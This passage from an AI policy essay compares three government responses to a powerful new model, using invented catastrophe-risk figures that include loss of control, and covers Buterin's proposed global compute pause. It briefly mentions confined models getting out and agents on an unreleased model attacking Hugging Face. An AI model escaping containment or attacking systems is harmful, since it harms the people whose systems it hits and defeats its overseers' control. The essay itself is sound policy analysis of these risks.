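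This works well for masks and secure software but less well for a powerful general model. Publishing the model gives it to defenders everywhere, but also to the 800 people in Bostrom's example. Critics usually object that d/acc can't stop someone who keeps building dangerous AI, and that defences may arrive too late if AI advances quickly. It also relies on people paying for protection that mostly benefits others, which they often don't do.

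In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin proposed that governments be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if milder measures, such as legal liability, proved insufficient. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. To limit this power, the permission would apply to all the chips at once, so that nobody could exempt particular ones. So even a leading advocate of decentralised defence thinks people may need a centralised way to slow AI development.

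### Three policies for one new model

Suppose a company has just trained a general model that finds software flaws better than any existing one and could seriously help a trained biologist. Competitors will match it within six months unless something stops them. Governments could choose among three policies:

- They could forbid any model above a set level of capability. The company would lock this one away, and hospitals would keep using older models to work through known flaws.
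- They could forbid general agents but allow narrow tools. The company couldn't release the model as an agent, but it could sell a program that only repairs code.
- They could let development continue with defenders first. Software maintainers and hospitals would get the model for a few months before anyone else.

The figures below are invented. They give the chance of a catastrophe over ten years from each cause, starting at 3% for software attacks and 1% for engineered pathogens.

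| Policy | Software attack | Pathogen | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything above the line, and all comply | 3% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Stop everything above the line, but one country cheats | 6% | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Keep narrow tools, and all comply | 2% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Keep narrow tools, but one country cheats | 4% | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| Continue with defenders first | 1.5% | 2% | 3% | 6.5% |

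On these figures, stopping everything above the line is better than continuing if the chance of cheating is below about 36%, and allowing narrow tools is better than continuing if that chance is below about 58%. Like the earlier test of whether a defensive AI lowers the total risk, this comparison is useful mainly for showing which facts matter.

Stopping at a capability line becomes more attractive if inspectors can reliably find large training runs, if confined models keep getting out, or if defenders are slow. Suppose hospitals couldn't install most repairs before competitors released their models, so that the software risk under continued development was 3.5% instead of 1.5%. Continuing would then carry an 8.5% risk, and a complete stop would be better unless the chance of cheating was above about 64%. But to stop at a capability line, governments would have to measure capability well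 enough to draw one, and a limit on computing power is only a rough substitute.

The case for keeping narrow tools is strongest if a dedicated code repairer or a model for recognising dangerous DNA works nearly as well as a general model. Regulators would also need to be able to check that a tool was narrow. Otherwise a company could build a general agent into a product that appears only to repair code, and a hacker might find a way to reach it. A ban on all new general models might also make narrow tools worse, because companies can often build them from general ones. MIRI's agreement partly deals with this by letting companies give existing models a limited amount of extra training.

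Continuing with defenders first makes most sense if a rival is close behind and won't stop, defenders can install repairs quickly, and the company can keep its model contained. If better containment cut the risk of losing control from 3% to 0.5%, the total risk would fall to 4%, the same as with a complete stop and no cheating. Elon Musk suggested that companies could keep researching but hold back new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse, but it wouldn't be enough to keep a model contained. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a model OpenAI had never released.

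The chance of cheating also depends on politics, which could change quickly. Trump opposed a slowdown in September, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh notes. Amodei is now asking for binding federal rules. American law could slow American companies fairly soon. But to check whether a Chinese laboratory had slowed as well, the two governments would have to let inspectors into each other's data centres.
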